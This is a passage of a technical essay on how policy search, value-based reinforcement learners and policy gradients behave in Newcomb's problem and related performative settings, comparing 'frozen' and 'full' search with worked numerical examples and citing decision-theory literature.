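The usual guarantee that no round lowers the expected reward depends on the M-step raising the lower bound on log J. The frozen M-step raises the part of the bound that contains the action probabilities without accounting for the part that contains the prediction probabilities. In the first round above, as p goes from 1/2 to 1/3, the action part rises by 0.057 and the prediction part falls by 0.290. The lower bound therefore drops by 0.233, so log J can fall, and in this round it falls by 0.118.

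A round of frozen search never lowers the expected reward calculated with f held at its old value. This reward is J(a, f) = 10f + 5(1 − a), where a is the probability that the agent one-boxes and f is the probability that the box is full. The first round raises it from 7.50 to J(1/3, 1/2) = 8.33. Then the predictor reads the new policy, f also drops to 1/3, and the expected reward falls to 6.67.

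The improvement proof by Štrupl and colleagues shows the same failure in another way. They first show that using the new policy once, and the old one afterwards, raises the expected return by the variance of the action values divided by their average. At p = 1/2 the two actions are worth 5 and 10, so the variance is 6.25, the average is 7.5 and the gain is 0.83, which matches the rise from 7.50 to 8.33. To extend this result to using the new policy always, the proof assumes that the reward for a given action in a given state is the same under both policies. This assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, because when p falls to 1/3, the value of one-boxing falls from 5 to 3.33 and that of two-boxing from 10 to 8.33. Their theorem that the method reaches the best policy holds for Markov decision processes, but the same formula leads to the worst policy in Newcomb's problem.

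*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning in environments that react to the deployed policy. It splits the difference in value between a new policy and an old one into two amounts. The first is what the new policy gains while the environment still responds to the old one, and the second is the change in value when the environment responds to the new policy instead. Applied to the first frozen round, this split gives +0.83 and −1.67, a net loss of 0.83. Frozen search optimizes only the first amount.

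### A decline slow enough to miss

With a million dollars in the opaque box and 1,000 in the transparent one, frozen search still ends in two-boxing, but slowly. When the probability p of one-boxing is 1/2, one-boxing earns 500,000 dollars on average and two-boxing earns 501,000, so a round multiplies the odds of one-boxing by about 0.998. While p is well above 0.001, each round increases the probability of two-boxing by about 0.1% of its current value.

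| Rounds from p = 0.5 | p | Expected reward (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 500,500 |
| 10 | 0.495 | about 495,500 |
| 100 | about 0.45 | about 448,000 |
| 688 | just under 0.01 | about 10,000 |

Once p is near 0.001, the sure prize is worth about as much as the chance of a full box, and p falls below one in a million within 15 more rounds.

A policy that starts at p = 0.99 is still at 0.973 after 1,000 rounds and takes about 3,900 rounds to reach one half, so somebody who stopped the search early could easily conclude that it had settled on one-boxing. The direction of change is a better guide than the current value of p, because p is falling here and full search would raise it.

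The decline would be even harder to see if the planner estimated the two averages from trials instead of calculating them. At p = 1/2, a single trial's payoff varies by about 500,000 dollars either way, so the planner would need about 500,000 trials of each action to reduce the standard error of the difference to 1,000 dollars. With small batches, chance would move p much more than the sure prize does. A batch with no two-boxing would even set p to 1 permanently, because an action whose weight falls to zero cannot regain any. A sampled run that ends in one-boxing is therefore poor evidence that the search took account of the predictor.

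### Two ways to hold a prediction fixed

So far the planner has held the prediction constant within each update and recomputed it from the new policy before the next one. A planner could also fix the prediction at the start and keep it for the whole search. Both procedures end in two-boxing, but the second also gives a wrong forecast of what the final policy will earn.

Suppose the planner assumes throughout that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth 10 and two-boxing 15, and each round multiplies the odds of one-boxing by 2/3. Because the payoffs are constant, this is an ordinary planning problem and the improvement guarantee fully applies again. From an even start, the calculated reward rises every round, from 12.5 toward 15. If the predictor reads the policy that the planner finally deploys, however, the actual reward approaches 5 as the number of rounds grows. After ten rounds,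 p is 0.017, the calculated reward is 14.91, and the policy would actually earn 5.09.

If the planner fixes the probability of a full box at f, it forecasts a payoff of 10f + 5 for always two-boxing. The actual payoff is 5, so the forecast is too high by 10f. For example, when f is one half, the planner forecasts 10 and gets 5. The forecast is right only if the planner assumed an empty box from the start.

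When the planner recomputes the prediction, anyone monitoring the search can clearly see that something is wrong, because the recorded expected reward falls from 7.50 to nearly 5. If the planner instead fixes the prediction once, the recorded reward improves steadily and the problem stays hidden until deployment.

A lending example by Basu and colleagues has the second structure. A bank approves loans according to credit scores, and its approval rate shifts the average score of later applicants. If the bank chooses its threshold for the initial distribution of scores, it optimizes for a population that its policy will change. In their simulation, averaged over 20 runs, this threshold earned a different amount from the one chosen to account for the shift. Recomputing the threshold between updates is closer to repeated retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou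 and Radanovic, 2022) proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy under suitable conditions.

### The same omission in policy gradients

Like expectation-maximization, some derivations of the policy gradient drop the predictor term. The policy gradient is the slope of expected reward with respect to the policy parameters. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with human preferences, both set the terms for the starting state and the transitions to zero. This leaves the REINFORCE estimator, which multiplies the reward of each sampled history by the slope of the log-probability of its actions.

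On Newcomb's problem with these payoffs, the standard estimator averages −5, which is only the action part of the slope. The full slope is +5, so the estimator's average has the wrong sign. Training on real trials against a real predictor does not correct this, because the estimator still credits rewards only to the actions, even though the sampled rewards accurately reflect the current prediction.

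Basu and colleagues prove a corrected theorem that keeps the classical term and adds two others, one for how transitions respond to the policy and one for how rewards do. The one-state version of Newcomb's problem has no transitions, so the reward term supplies the missing +10. Calculating that term requires knowing or estimating how the environment responds to the learner's parameters. The simplest way to estimate the total slope is to try two values of p and compare the average rewards. The average reward is 7.5 at p = 0.5 and 8.0 at p = 0.6, and this difference already includes the effect of the predictor's response, so the learner doesn't need a model of the predictor.

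### Whether the filled boxes justify freezing

A causal decision theorist need not regard the frozen update as a mistake, because the contents of the boxes are already settled when the agent acts. This is a dominance argument, which favours an option that is better than the alternative in every possible state of the world. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, set it against the principle of maximizing expected utility, which seems to favour one-boxing. An article in Scientific American (1974) made the argument clearer with a case in which other people can see into the opaque box from the far side. Whatever they see, they know that the agent would get another 1,000 dollars by taking both boxes.

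The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes an act's auspiciousness from its efficacy. An act is auspicious if it is a sign of a good outcome and efficacious if it helps bring one about. To make expected utility measure efficacy, causal decision theory replaces the conditional probability of a state given an act with a causal probability, which is the same for every act that cannot influence the state. Neal cites the philosopher David Lewis for the same requirement. Frozen search meets it because it uses one probability of a full box to evaluate both actions.

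When the predictor reads the policy, the prediction and the action are independent once p is known. Even someone who goes by evidence alone should therefore value two-boxing at 5 more than one-boxing if they are sure of p. This weakens an objection made by many readers of Scientific American, that dominance reasoning assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the actions and that in Newcomb's problem they are not. The dependence those readers had in mind is between the prediction and p.

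The better reply to dominance is therefore about the parameters. They were in place before the predictor looked, and they affected what it did. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws the distinction with a causal diagram. The diagram has no arrow from the act to the prediction, since the prediction comes first, but it has one from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, through education for example, if the aim is the highest average payoff. Let Δ be the amount by which causal decision theory, compared with evidential decision theory, raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential decision theory to recommend one-boxing, causal decision theory does better only when

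Δ < S / L

The threshold is 0.001 with the traditional prizes and 0.5 with the payoffs of 5 and 10. The same inequality follows from comparing p = 0 with p = 1 in the search, because moving to one-boxing gives up S and gains LΔ. A predictor that reads p exactly has Δ = 1. If the policy has no effect on the prediction, Δ = 0, and frozen search and full search are the same.

Sjölander's model preserves the two-boxer's claim about acts, since an agent in it who follows causal decision theory and has correct beliefs still takes both boxes. The two-boxer can also accept the claim about policies. In the version of the argument in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, a two-boxer agrees that the predictor rewards people with irrational dispositions, but says that this is no reason to leave money behind once the box is full or empty. Dominance shows that drawing two-boxing pays more than drawing one-boxing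 for a given prediction, while the reply shows that p = 1 is the best setting for parameters the predictor has yet to read. Frozen search with a recomputed prediction uses the dominance result to choose parameters for the next reading, which dominance does not support. Each update would be an improvement if the boxes stayed as they were, but the predictor refills them according to the updated parameters.

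Neal discusses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's proposal that a participant's decision precedes the prediction even if they consider the question only afterwards, because thinking just reveals a view they already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. For a program, whether the decision precedes the prediction depends on whether its parameters can change after the predictor reads them. If they cannot, Spohn's description is accurate and the planner should choose the parameters by full search. If the program can keep updating, Neal's objection applies. For example, if the predictor reads p = 1, fills the box and never looks again, an agent that then runs a frozen search with the box assumed full will move to two-boxing and receive the 15 that the search forecast. This works only if the predictor reads the current parameters alone, because one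 that also read the update rule could foresee the change and leave the box empty.

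## Newcomb's problem for learners that estimate the value of each action

If a value-based learner keeps exploring and its policy converges, it ends up two-boxing against a predictor that reads its policy. This follows from a theorem that Bell and colleagues proved for Newcomblike decision processes in general. With their payoffs, such a learner earns 5, the same as frozen search and half as much as full search. The theorem does not cover learners whose policies never converge, and some of those one-box almost all the time.

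### How the learners work

A value-based learner keeps an estimate, Q, of the future reward that follows each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way toward what it has just observed:

new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (reward + γ · value of the next state)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The three methods that Bell and colleagues consider differ in how they value the next state. Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action there, SARSA uses the estimate for the action the learner actually takes next, and Expected SARSA averages the estimates using the policy's probabilities. Newcomb's problem has one state and no later rewards, so the three methods are identical here, and each estimate is an average of the rewards received for taking that action.

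A second rule turns the estimates into a policy. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax learner gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where a higher temperature β makes the probabilities more even. Bell and colleagues usually let ε or β shrink toward zero, so the learner becomes greedy. If ε or β shrinks slowly enough, the learner still tries every action infinitely often.

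Neither rule includes a predictor. Bell and colleagues study these learners anyway because the methods are well developed and because they expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy.

### Why the final policy must be ratifiable

The theorem applies to any learner that becomes greedy and whose estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values of the actions under the final policy. If such a learner's policy converges, the final policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often.

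The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learner facing Newcomb's problem settled on one-boxing with probability 0.7. The box would be full 70% of the time, so one-boxing would be worth 7 and two-boxing 12. The learner would eventually estimate these values accurately and, as it became greedy, stop one-boxing, so it could not have settled on 0.7. The same reasoning rules out always one-boxing, where the values are 10 and 15. If the learner always two-boxes, the values are 0 and 5, so it is already taking the better action.

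Bell and colleagues show that all three methods' estimates become accurate in the limit if the process is continuous, the learner explores infinitely often and the learning rates are suitable. This result applies to learners that store their estimates in a table. The main theorem also covers learners that use a neural network, as long as the network's estimates converge to the true values.

A second theorem shows that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable policy. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that assign a set of points to each point and gives conditions under which some point must belong to the set assigned to it. Here the points are policies, and the rule assigns to each policy all the policies that take only actions that are best when the predictor reads the original policy. A policy that belongs to its own set is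 strongly ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, every policy is assigned the same set, which contains only the policy of always two-boxing. A discontinuous process may have no strongly ratifiable policy, and even in a continuous process, a learner may never reach one.

In an ordinary decision process, switching to a more valuable action would be harmless because the best policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of a state equals the value of the best action available there. The equation fails in Newcomb's problem, where the state is worth 10 under the best policy but the most valuable action is worth 15. Switching to a more valuable action works only when the switch leaves the values unchanged.

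### What changes when exploration stops

A learner that stops trying an action may keep a wrong estimate of its value forever. Bell and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for this case, requiring accurate estimates only for the actions the learner takes infinitely often. The theorem guarantees only that the final policy is weakly ratifiable, so the learner can get stuck always one-boxing.

For example, a simple learner might try each action once while its policy is an even mixture, then always take the action with the higher average reward. Its first attempt at one-boxing pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. If it pays 0, two-boxing looks better from then on, and the learner earns 5 on every later trial. If it pays 10, the learner ends up one-boxing, even if its first attempt at two-boxing paid 15. In that case the predictor now reads a policy that always two-boxes, so the next two attempts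 pay 5 each and bring the average down to 8.33. The learner therefore has an even chance of finishing at each policy. If it finishes at one-boxing, it never finds out that two-boxing would now pay 15, so it keeps earning twice as much as it would at the ratifiable policy.

### Learners whose policies never settle

Some learners keep switching between actions forever. Bell and colleagues ask what share of the time each action can take up in the long run, for one-state problems and learners that become greedy. They prove three conditions on these long-run shares, assuming that the shares converge:

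- All the actions with a positive share must be equally good when the learner plays each of them all the time.
- If several actions have a positive share, then for each of them some other action must look at least as good while the learner is mostly playing it. Otherwise the learner could stay with it forever.
- An action may have a share of zero even though the learner explores it infinitely often. If the exploration happens mainly while the learner is playing its usual actions, there are two possible reasons: the action looks no better than one of the usual ones, or it earns less than they do once the learner plays it all the time.

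The first condition excludes a lasting mixture in Newcomb's problem, because always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. The learner must therefore take the same action in all but a vanishing share of the trials. The third condition allows that action to be one-boxing. Two-boxing looks better when a habitual one-boxer explores it, because it then earns 15, but it earns only 5 once it becomes the habit.

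A short calculation with the same payoffs shows that an epsilon-greedy learner can behave this way, though the theorems do not establish that a learner will. Suppose one-boxing has averaged 10 over many trials and two-boxing has averaged 9.98 over 100 trials. The learner then two-boxes while exploring, finds the box full and receives 15, which raises the two-boxing average to 10.03. The learner now prefers two-boxing, so the predictor reads a policy that two-boxes almost every time and leaves the box empty. On the next trial the learner two-boxes and receives 5, the average falls back to 9.98, and the learner returns to one-boxing.

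Each exploratory two-boxing thus leads to about one deliberate two-boxing. With an exploration rate of 1%, the learner two-boxes on about 2% of trials and earns about 9.9 on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem on ratifiable policies, because the policy keeps jumping from nearly certain one-boxing to nearly certain two-boxing and back. For any given reading of the policy, two-boxing still earns 5 more. This advantage doesn't show in the averages because the predictor leaves the box empty on about half of the two-boxing trials but fills it on nearly all the one-boxing trials.

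The outcome depends on the learner's early experience. If the learner settles into two-boxing before one-boxing has produced good results, it usually finds an empty box when it explores one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing. A softmax learner that cools slowly is less likely to move away from two-boxing. Its probabilities change gradually, so it tries both actions while the predictor's reading of its policy stays nearly the same, and its estimates reflect the advantage of two-boxing. In experiments by Bell and colleagues, slowly cooled softmax learners reached strongly ratifiable policies in many problems.

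The learners and the two searches respond differently when they start close to a pure policy:

| Method | Starting near always one-boxing | Starting near always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | Approaches one-boxing | Moves away |
| Frozen search | Moves away | Approaches two-boxing |
| Softmax learner, slow cooling | Moves away | Approaches two-boxing |
| Epsilon-greedy learner, averaged rewards | Keeps switching, mostly one-boxing | Approaches two-boxing |

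Frozen search matches the softmax learner because it calculates the values of both actions under the current prediction. The epsilon-greedy learner's averages include rewards from earlier predictions, and these outdated rewards keep it near the better policy.

### Predictors that read the action

Other studies report that the same kinds of learner learn to one-box. In some of these studies, the predictor forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy, whatever policy produced it. If the accuracy is c, one-boxing is worth 10c and two-boxing is worth 5 + 10(1 − c). These values don't depend on the policy, so the problem is an ordinary decision process in which each action has a fixed average reward. One-boxing is better whenever c is above 0.75. At 90% accuracy, for example, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth 6, and a learner that explores enough will learn that one-boxing is better.

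Exploration leads to different rewards with the two kinds of predictor. When a habitual one-boxer tries two-boxing, an accurate action-reading predictor has usually foreseen it and left the box empty, so the learner gets 5. A policy-reading predictor knows only that two-boxing is improbable and has almost certainly filled the box, so the learner gets 15. An action-reading predictor therefore has to anticipate even the learner's random exploration. A simulation can easily do this by drawing the action first and then setting the box to match it with probability c.

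Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a problem of this kind. Two undersea oil wells are leaking, and a robot must decide whether to repair one without knowing whether a human in a submarine will repair the other. In the Newcomb version, repairing corresponds to one-boxing, and a forecast that the human will repair corresponds to a full box. If the robot repairs, it loses 2,000 when the forecast is "repair" and 4,000 when the forecast is "no repair". If it does not repair, it loses 1,000 and 3,000 respectively.

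Multiplying Bell and colleagues' payoffs by 200 and subtracting 4,000 gives these numbers. The two problems therefore have the same incentives, so any difference in what learners do must come from the predictor or the learning method. Meyer and colleagues kept the probability that the forecast matched the robot's action constant within each run and varied it between runs. They tested a SARSA learner and a learner that averaged past payoffs, both of which chose actions epsilon-greedily. They ran each learner for 10,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs.

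Both learners repaired when the accuracy was high and did not when it was close to zero. Near 0.75, where the two actions are equally good, the SARSA learner chose at random. The learner that averaged payoffs came closer to the choices that maximize expected utility. Meyer and colleagues also simulated a prisoner's dilemma with the same losses but no link between the other robot's choice and the learner's own. In this game, learners that received only their own payoffs stopped repairing, while those that received the sum of both robots' payoffs repaired.

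These results concern a different predictor from the one behind the claim that reinforcement learning leads to two-boxing, so the two can seem to conflict. A result about Newcomb's problem is hard to interpret for a learner without knowing whether the predictor is accurate about each action drawn or only about the policy as a whole.

### Policy gradients on the same payoffs

Bell and colleagues left open how policy-gradient or model-based learners would behave. The derivation in the previous section predicts that the standard policy gradient will reduce one-boxing, because it omits the predictor term. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a test in which the language model Kimi K2.6 plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2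 points and the cooperator loses 1.

The payoffs are again those of Bell and colleagues, now divided by 5 and reduced by 1, with cooperation in place of one-boxing. The copy acts as the predictor because its choice is a separate draw from the same policy. The best policy is to always cooperate, but the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always defect. This agrees with a general observation by Bell and colleagues. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

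The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 32 prompts in every training step. They graded each answer by its average score against the other 15 and reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperating answer gets a grade of −0.07 and each defecting answer gets 1.07, so training makes defection more likely. But the average grade is 0.5 in this group and would fall to 0 if all 16 answers defected.

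Training converged after 70 steps. When asked directly which decision theory is correct, the model was then 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as it had been before training. On 130 benchmark questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training. The researchers chose the setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in more general training with several agents.

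The model-based agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* finds the best policy by scoring whole policies, but its designers gave it the predictor's rule instead of having it learn the rule.

### Learning the value of whole policies

One-boxing can also win against a policy-reading predictor if the learning process rewards policies instead of actions. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) studies an evolutionary version in which predictors meet players at random and forecast each player's choice by observing the player's type. One type takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes, and the other ignores it and two-boxes. When players are predictable, evolution favours the one-boxers. With the payoffs of 10 and 5, and types that reproduce in proportion to what they earn, the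 odds of meeting a one-boxer would double each generation. Frozen search also multiplies odds by a ratio of payoffs, but it compares actions under a shared prediction, whereas each type here faces its own prediction.

Oesterheld (2018) draws a related conclusion about learners that repeat whatever has gone well, in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. Bell and colleagues group both works with studies in which the learner assigns values directly to whatever it chooses, such as a policy. Their own learners instead choose a policy but assign values to actions.

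They also noted that learning to predict expected reward as a function of the policy would in principle avoid the problems of their own learners, but they left open how practical this would be. They had in mind the method in *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020), which trains a neural network on a collection of policies and their measured returns. The network receives a "fingerprint" of each policy, which is the policy's outputs in a set of artificial states that the network learns to choose. Gradient ascent through the trained network then improves a policy without further trials. On a pole-balancing task, Harb and colleagues removed every policy that scored above 30 out of 100 from the training data. The search still found nearly optimal multilayer policies, while a network that received the raw weights of multilayer policies failed. On a swimming task, all five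 searches beat the published scores of three standard algorithms.

Later work made the idea practical on harder problems, but it needed a lot of data. In *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and matched standard methods. Their method needed at least 2,048 simulations running in parallel, and with fewer it struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum return. They also had to limit the size of the policy's weights to keep training stable. Unlike Harb and colleagues, they got better results from raw weights than from fingerprints.

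Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, estimate the value Q(a, π) of each action in each state but add the policy as an input. For a problem with one state, their gradient is

slope of J = Σ [ slope of π(a) · Q(a, π) + π(a) · slope of Q(a, π) ]

where the sum runs over the actions and the last slope measures how an action's value changes with the policy. An ordinary value estimate has no policy input, so it cannot provide that part. In ordinary decision processes the second part reflects the agent's own later actions. In Newcomb's problem it would be the predictor term, the +10 that turns a slope of −5 into +5. Bai and colleagues obtained strong results on simulated dog and humanoid bodies, but like the other two groups, they tested their method only on ordinary decision processes.

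Anyone applying these methods to Newcomb's problem would need to collect the data carefully. Suppose the learner tossed a fair coin before each trial to choose between the always-one-boxing and always-two-boxing policies. If the predictor could see which policy was in use, the data would give one-boxing a value of 10 and two-boxing a value of 5. If the predictor knew only that the learner was tossing a coin, it would fill the box half the time under either policy. One-boxing would then have a value of 5 and two-boxing a value of 10, so the learner would choose two-boxing.

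## Inaccurate predictors and predictors with a sharp threshold

Full search one-boxes in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor is accurate enough. With prizes of 10 and 5, it must be right more than 75% of the time, while with the traditional dollar amounts slightly more than 50% is enough. If the predictor instead responds steeply to p, the probability of one-boxing, the best policy one-boxes only part of the time, and full search fails to find that policy if the starting p is too low. Frozen search two-boxes in all these cases.

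### How accurate the predictor must be

Suppose the predictor reads p but makes mistakes. Under the rule introduced earlier, a predictor of accuracy α fills the opaque box with probability

f(p) = (2α − 1)p + (1 − α)

A policy that always one-boxes then finds the box full with probability α, and a policy that always two-boxes finds it full with probability 1 − α. As before, let L be the large prize and S the sure prize. The expected reward is

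J(p) = L f(p) + S(1 − p)

Its slope is L(2α − 1) − S, which is the same at every p. Full search therefore moves toward one-boxing from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1 if

α > 1/2 + S / (2L)

and toward two-boxing if α is below that value. The threshold is 0.75 for prizes of 10 and 5, 0.55 for prizes of 10 and 1, and 0.5005 for the traditional 1,000,000 and 1,000 dollars.

With prizes of 10 and 5, the two searches end up with these rewards:

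| Accuracy | J(p) | Full search earns | Frozen search earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5 + 5p | 10 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 6 + 3p | 9 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.60 | 9 − 3p | 9 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 10 − 5p | 10 | 10 |

Frozen search two-boxes at every accuracy, as shown earlier. It earns S + L(1 − α), so it profits from the predictor's mistakes. Below the threshold it finds the best policy, since the prediction depends too weakly on the policy for one-boxing to earn more.

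Errors also slow full search. If the planner models an error as a coin toss that can reverse a correct draw from the policy, each round still moves p by p(1 − p)/2 times the slope of log J. In three rounds, p rises from 0.500 to 0.645 at 90% accuracy, compared with 0.728 for a perfect predictor, and p doesn't move at exactly 75% accuracy.

The threshold is the same as for a predictor that forecasts the action, because both kinds of predictor fill the box equally often for any given policy. Neal derives the thresholds of 0.5005 and 0.55 for action predictors. Above these accuracies, a simple application of evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing.

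These thresholds are lower than many people expect. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks that many people would take one, and at that accuracy one-boxers average 600,000 dollars and two-boxers 401,000. If the predictor recognizes one type better than the other, one-boxing has the higher expected reward when the average of the two accuracies exceeds the threshold. Neal describes a predictor that correctly identifies 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The average is 0.55, so one-boxing has the higher expected reward, 200,000 dollars against 101,000, even though four in five one-boxers get nothing. Neal wonders whether supporters of evidential decision theory would take one box in that case.

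### An experiment that compares whole policies

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tested the accuracy condition in simulation with prizes of 10 and 1. The agent keeps a grid of candidate policies with different values of p. At every step, it calculates each candidate's expected reward in the worst environment it considers possible, chooses the candidate with the highest, and draws an action from it. The experiment varied the accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent two-boxed below 0.55, the accuracy at which every policy has an expected reward of 5.5, and one-boxed above it. Its average reward matched the theoretical optimum.

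Because the designers supplied the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, the agent had nothing to learn. It considered only one environment possible, so the worst case was the expected reward in that environment. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that an agent could learn the predictor's rule from experience.

J is a straight line in this problem, so one of the two pure policies is always optimal, and a grid containing only those two would have been enough. A finer grid is useful when the predictor's response is curved.

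### A steep predictor

Suppose the prizes are 10 and 5 again, and the predictor fills the box with probability

f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(p − 0.5)))

The probability that the box is full follows a logistic curve in p. The box is almost always empty when p is below 0.27 and almost always full when p is above 0.73. Between those values, the probability rises quickly.

Raising p slightly costs the agent S times the increase, because it collects the sure prize less often, and gains L times the resulting increase in f. Full search therefore raises p only where

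L × (slope of f) > S

Here the expected reward rises with p only where the slope of f exceeds 0.5. The slope is 20 f(1 − f), which is 5 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.5 at about p = 0.318 and p = 0.682. The expected reward therefore rises with p between those two points and falls outside them.

The M-step no longer has a simple formula, but the expression it maximizes has a single peak, which a program can find numerically. The search goes in opposite directions from starting points of 0.5 and 0.3:

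| Round | p from 0.5 | Expected reward | p from 0.3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 7.50 | 0.300 | 3.68 |
| 1 | 0.565 | 10.04 | 0.234 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 11.06 | 0.004 | 4.98 |
| 3 | 0.653 | 11.29 | below 0.001 | 5.00 |

The first search settles at about p = 0.682, and the second at always two-boxing. The expected reward never falls in either search, as guaranteed, but the second reaches a worse local maximum. At p = 0.2, for example, the predictor reacts so weakly that raising p by 0.01 gains about 0.005 from the opaque box and loses 0.05 of the sure prize. A search that relies on local information can't detect the large gain at higher values of p. Knowing the predictor's exact rule does not help, since full search already uses it.

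At p = 0.682, the expected reward is 11.33, which is more than the 10 that always one-boxing earns. The box is full 97.4% of the time, yet the agent takes both boxes on 32% of trials. The opaque box contributes 9.74 to the expected reward and the sure prize contributes 1.59. The agent is exploiting the predictor, whose forecasts match the action only about 67% of the time under this policy. If frozen search starts from p = 0.682, p falls below one half in two rounds and then continues to zero.

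This exploitation depends on the curve. Aaronson warns in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that flipping a coin doesn't avoid the dilemma when the predictor fills the box with probability p.

Neal describes a more natural source of curvature, a predictor that simulates the participant three times and follows the majority. If the participant and the simulations each one-box independently with probability p, the box is full with probability 3p² − 2p³, whose slope is 6p(1 − p). With the traditional prizes, the best p is about 0.99983, which earns about eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. With prizes of 10 and 5, the best p is about 0.908, and the expected reward is 10.22. Full search reaches this policy only if p starts above about 0.092.

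Neal also shows that participants could work out the 0.99983 themselves. A participant who might be the real person or any of the three simulations has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing loses the sure prize, and a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, whose choice matters only if the other two disagree. These considerations balance at exactly the same p. Neal takes this as evidence against the idea that the participant and the simulations are one person who must make a single choice, since randomizing helps only if they can choose differently.

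### A hard threshold

A predictor that knows p but can't foresee the draw makes the fewest mistakes by always forecasting the more likely action. If p is 0.7, it is right 70% of the time, whereas a predictor that forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.7 is right 58% of the time. The most accurate policy-reading predictor therefore has a hard threshold at 1/2, filling the box if p is above it and leaving the box empty otherwise.

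Abrupt responses are also common outside thought experiments. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Data from Wisconsin show a jump in actual graduation rates at the cutoff.

With prizes of 10 and 5, the expected reward against this predictor is 15 − 5p above 1/2 and 5 − 5p at or below it. Starting from p = 0.9, the two searches take identical steps until they reach the threshold:

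| Updates | p, frozen search | Expected reward | p, full search | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 10.50 | 0.900 | 10.50 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 10.71 | 0.857 | 10.71 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 11.00 | 0.800 | 11.00 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 11.36 | 0.727 | 11.36 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 11.80 | 0.640 | 11.80 |
| 5 | 0.542 | 12.29 | 0.542 | 12.29 |
| 6 | 0.441 | 2.79 | just above 0.5 | near 12.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 5.00 | just above 0.5 | near 12.5 |

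While the box is full, frozen search multiplies the odds of one-boxing by 2/3 in every round. For five updates this increases the expected reward, because the agent collects the sure prize more often and the predictor still fills the box. The sixth update takes p below 1/2, so the predictor leaves the box empty. One-boxing then earns nothing, so the E-step gives it no weight and the seventh update sets p to zero. Someone who saw only the first five updates would have no reason to prefer full search.

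Full search stops at the threshold because its M-step includes log f. The weighted histories all have a full box, which is impossible for any p at or below 1/2, so log f is minus infinity there. The M-step therefore never selects such a p, however far away it is.

Gradient ascent lacks this protection even when it includes the predictor term. Away from the jump, f is flat, so the predictor term is zero and the slope of the expected reward is −5 on both sides. A gradient method with a fixed step size would step past 1/2 and continue down to zero. To avoid this, it would need to check the expected reward after each step and reject any step that lowered it.

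If p starts at or below 1/2, both kinds of search get stuck on two-boxing. The box is empty, so every success comes from two-boxing, and both M-steps set p to zero in the first update.

Even the search that does well can't find an optimal policy, because none exists. Any p above 1/2 earns less than a p slightly closer to 1/2, but p = 1/2 itself earns only 2.5. The expected reward can get arbitrarily close to 12.5 without reaching it, and in practice a program stops at the smallest number above 1/2 that it can represent. This can't happen with the continuous responses that Bell and colleagues mostly assume, because the expected reward is then continuous and always has a maximum on the set of policies, which includes its own boundary.

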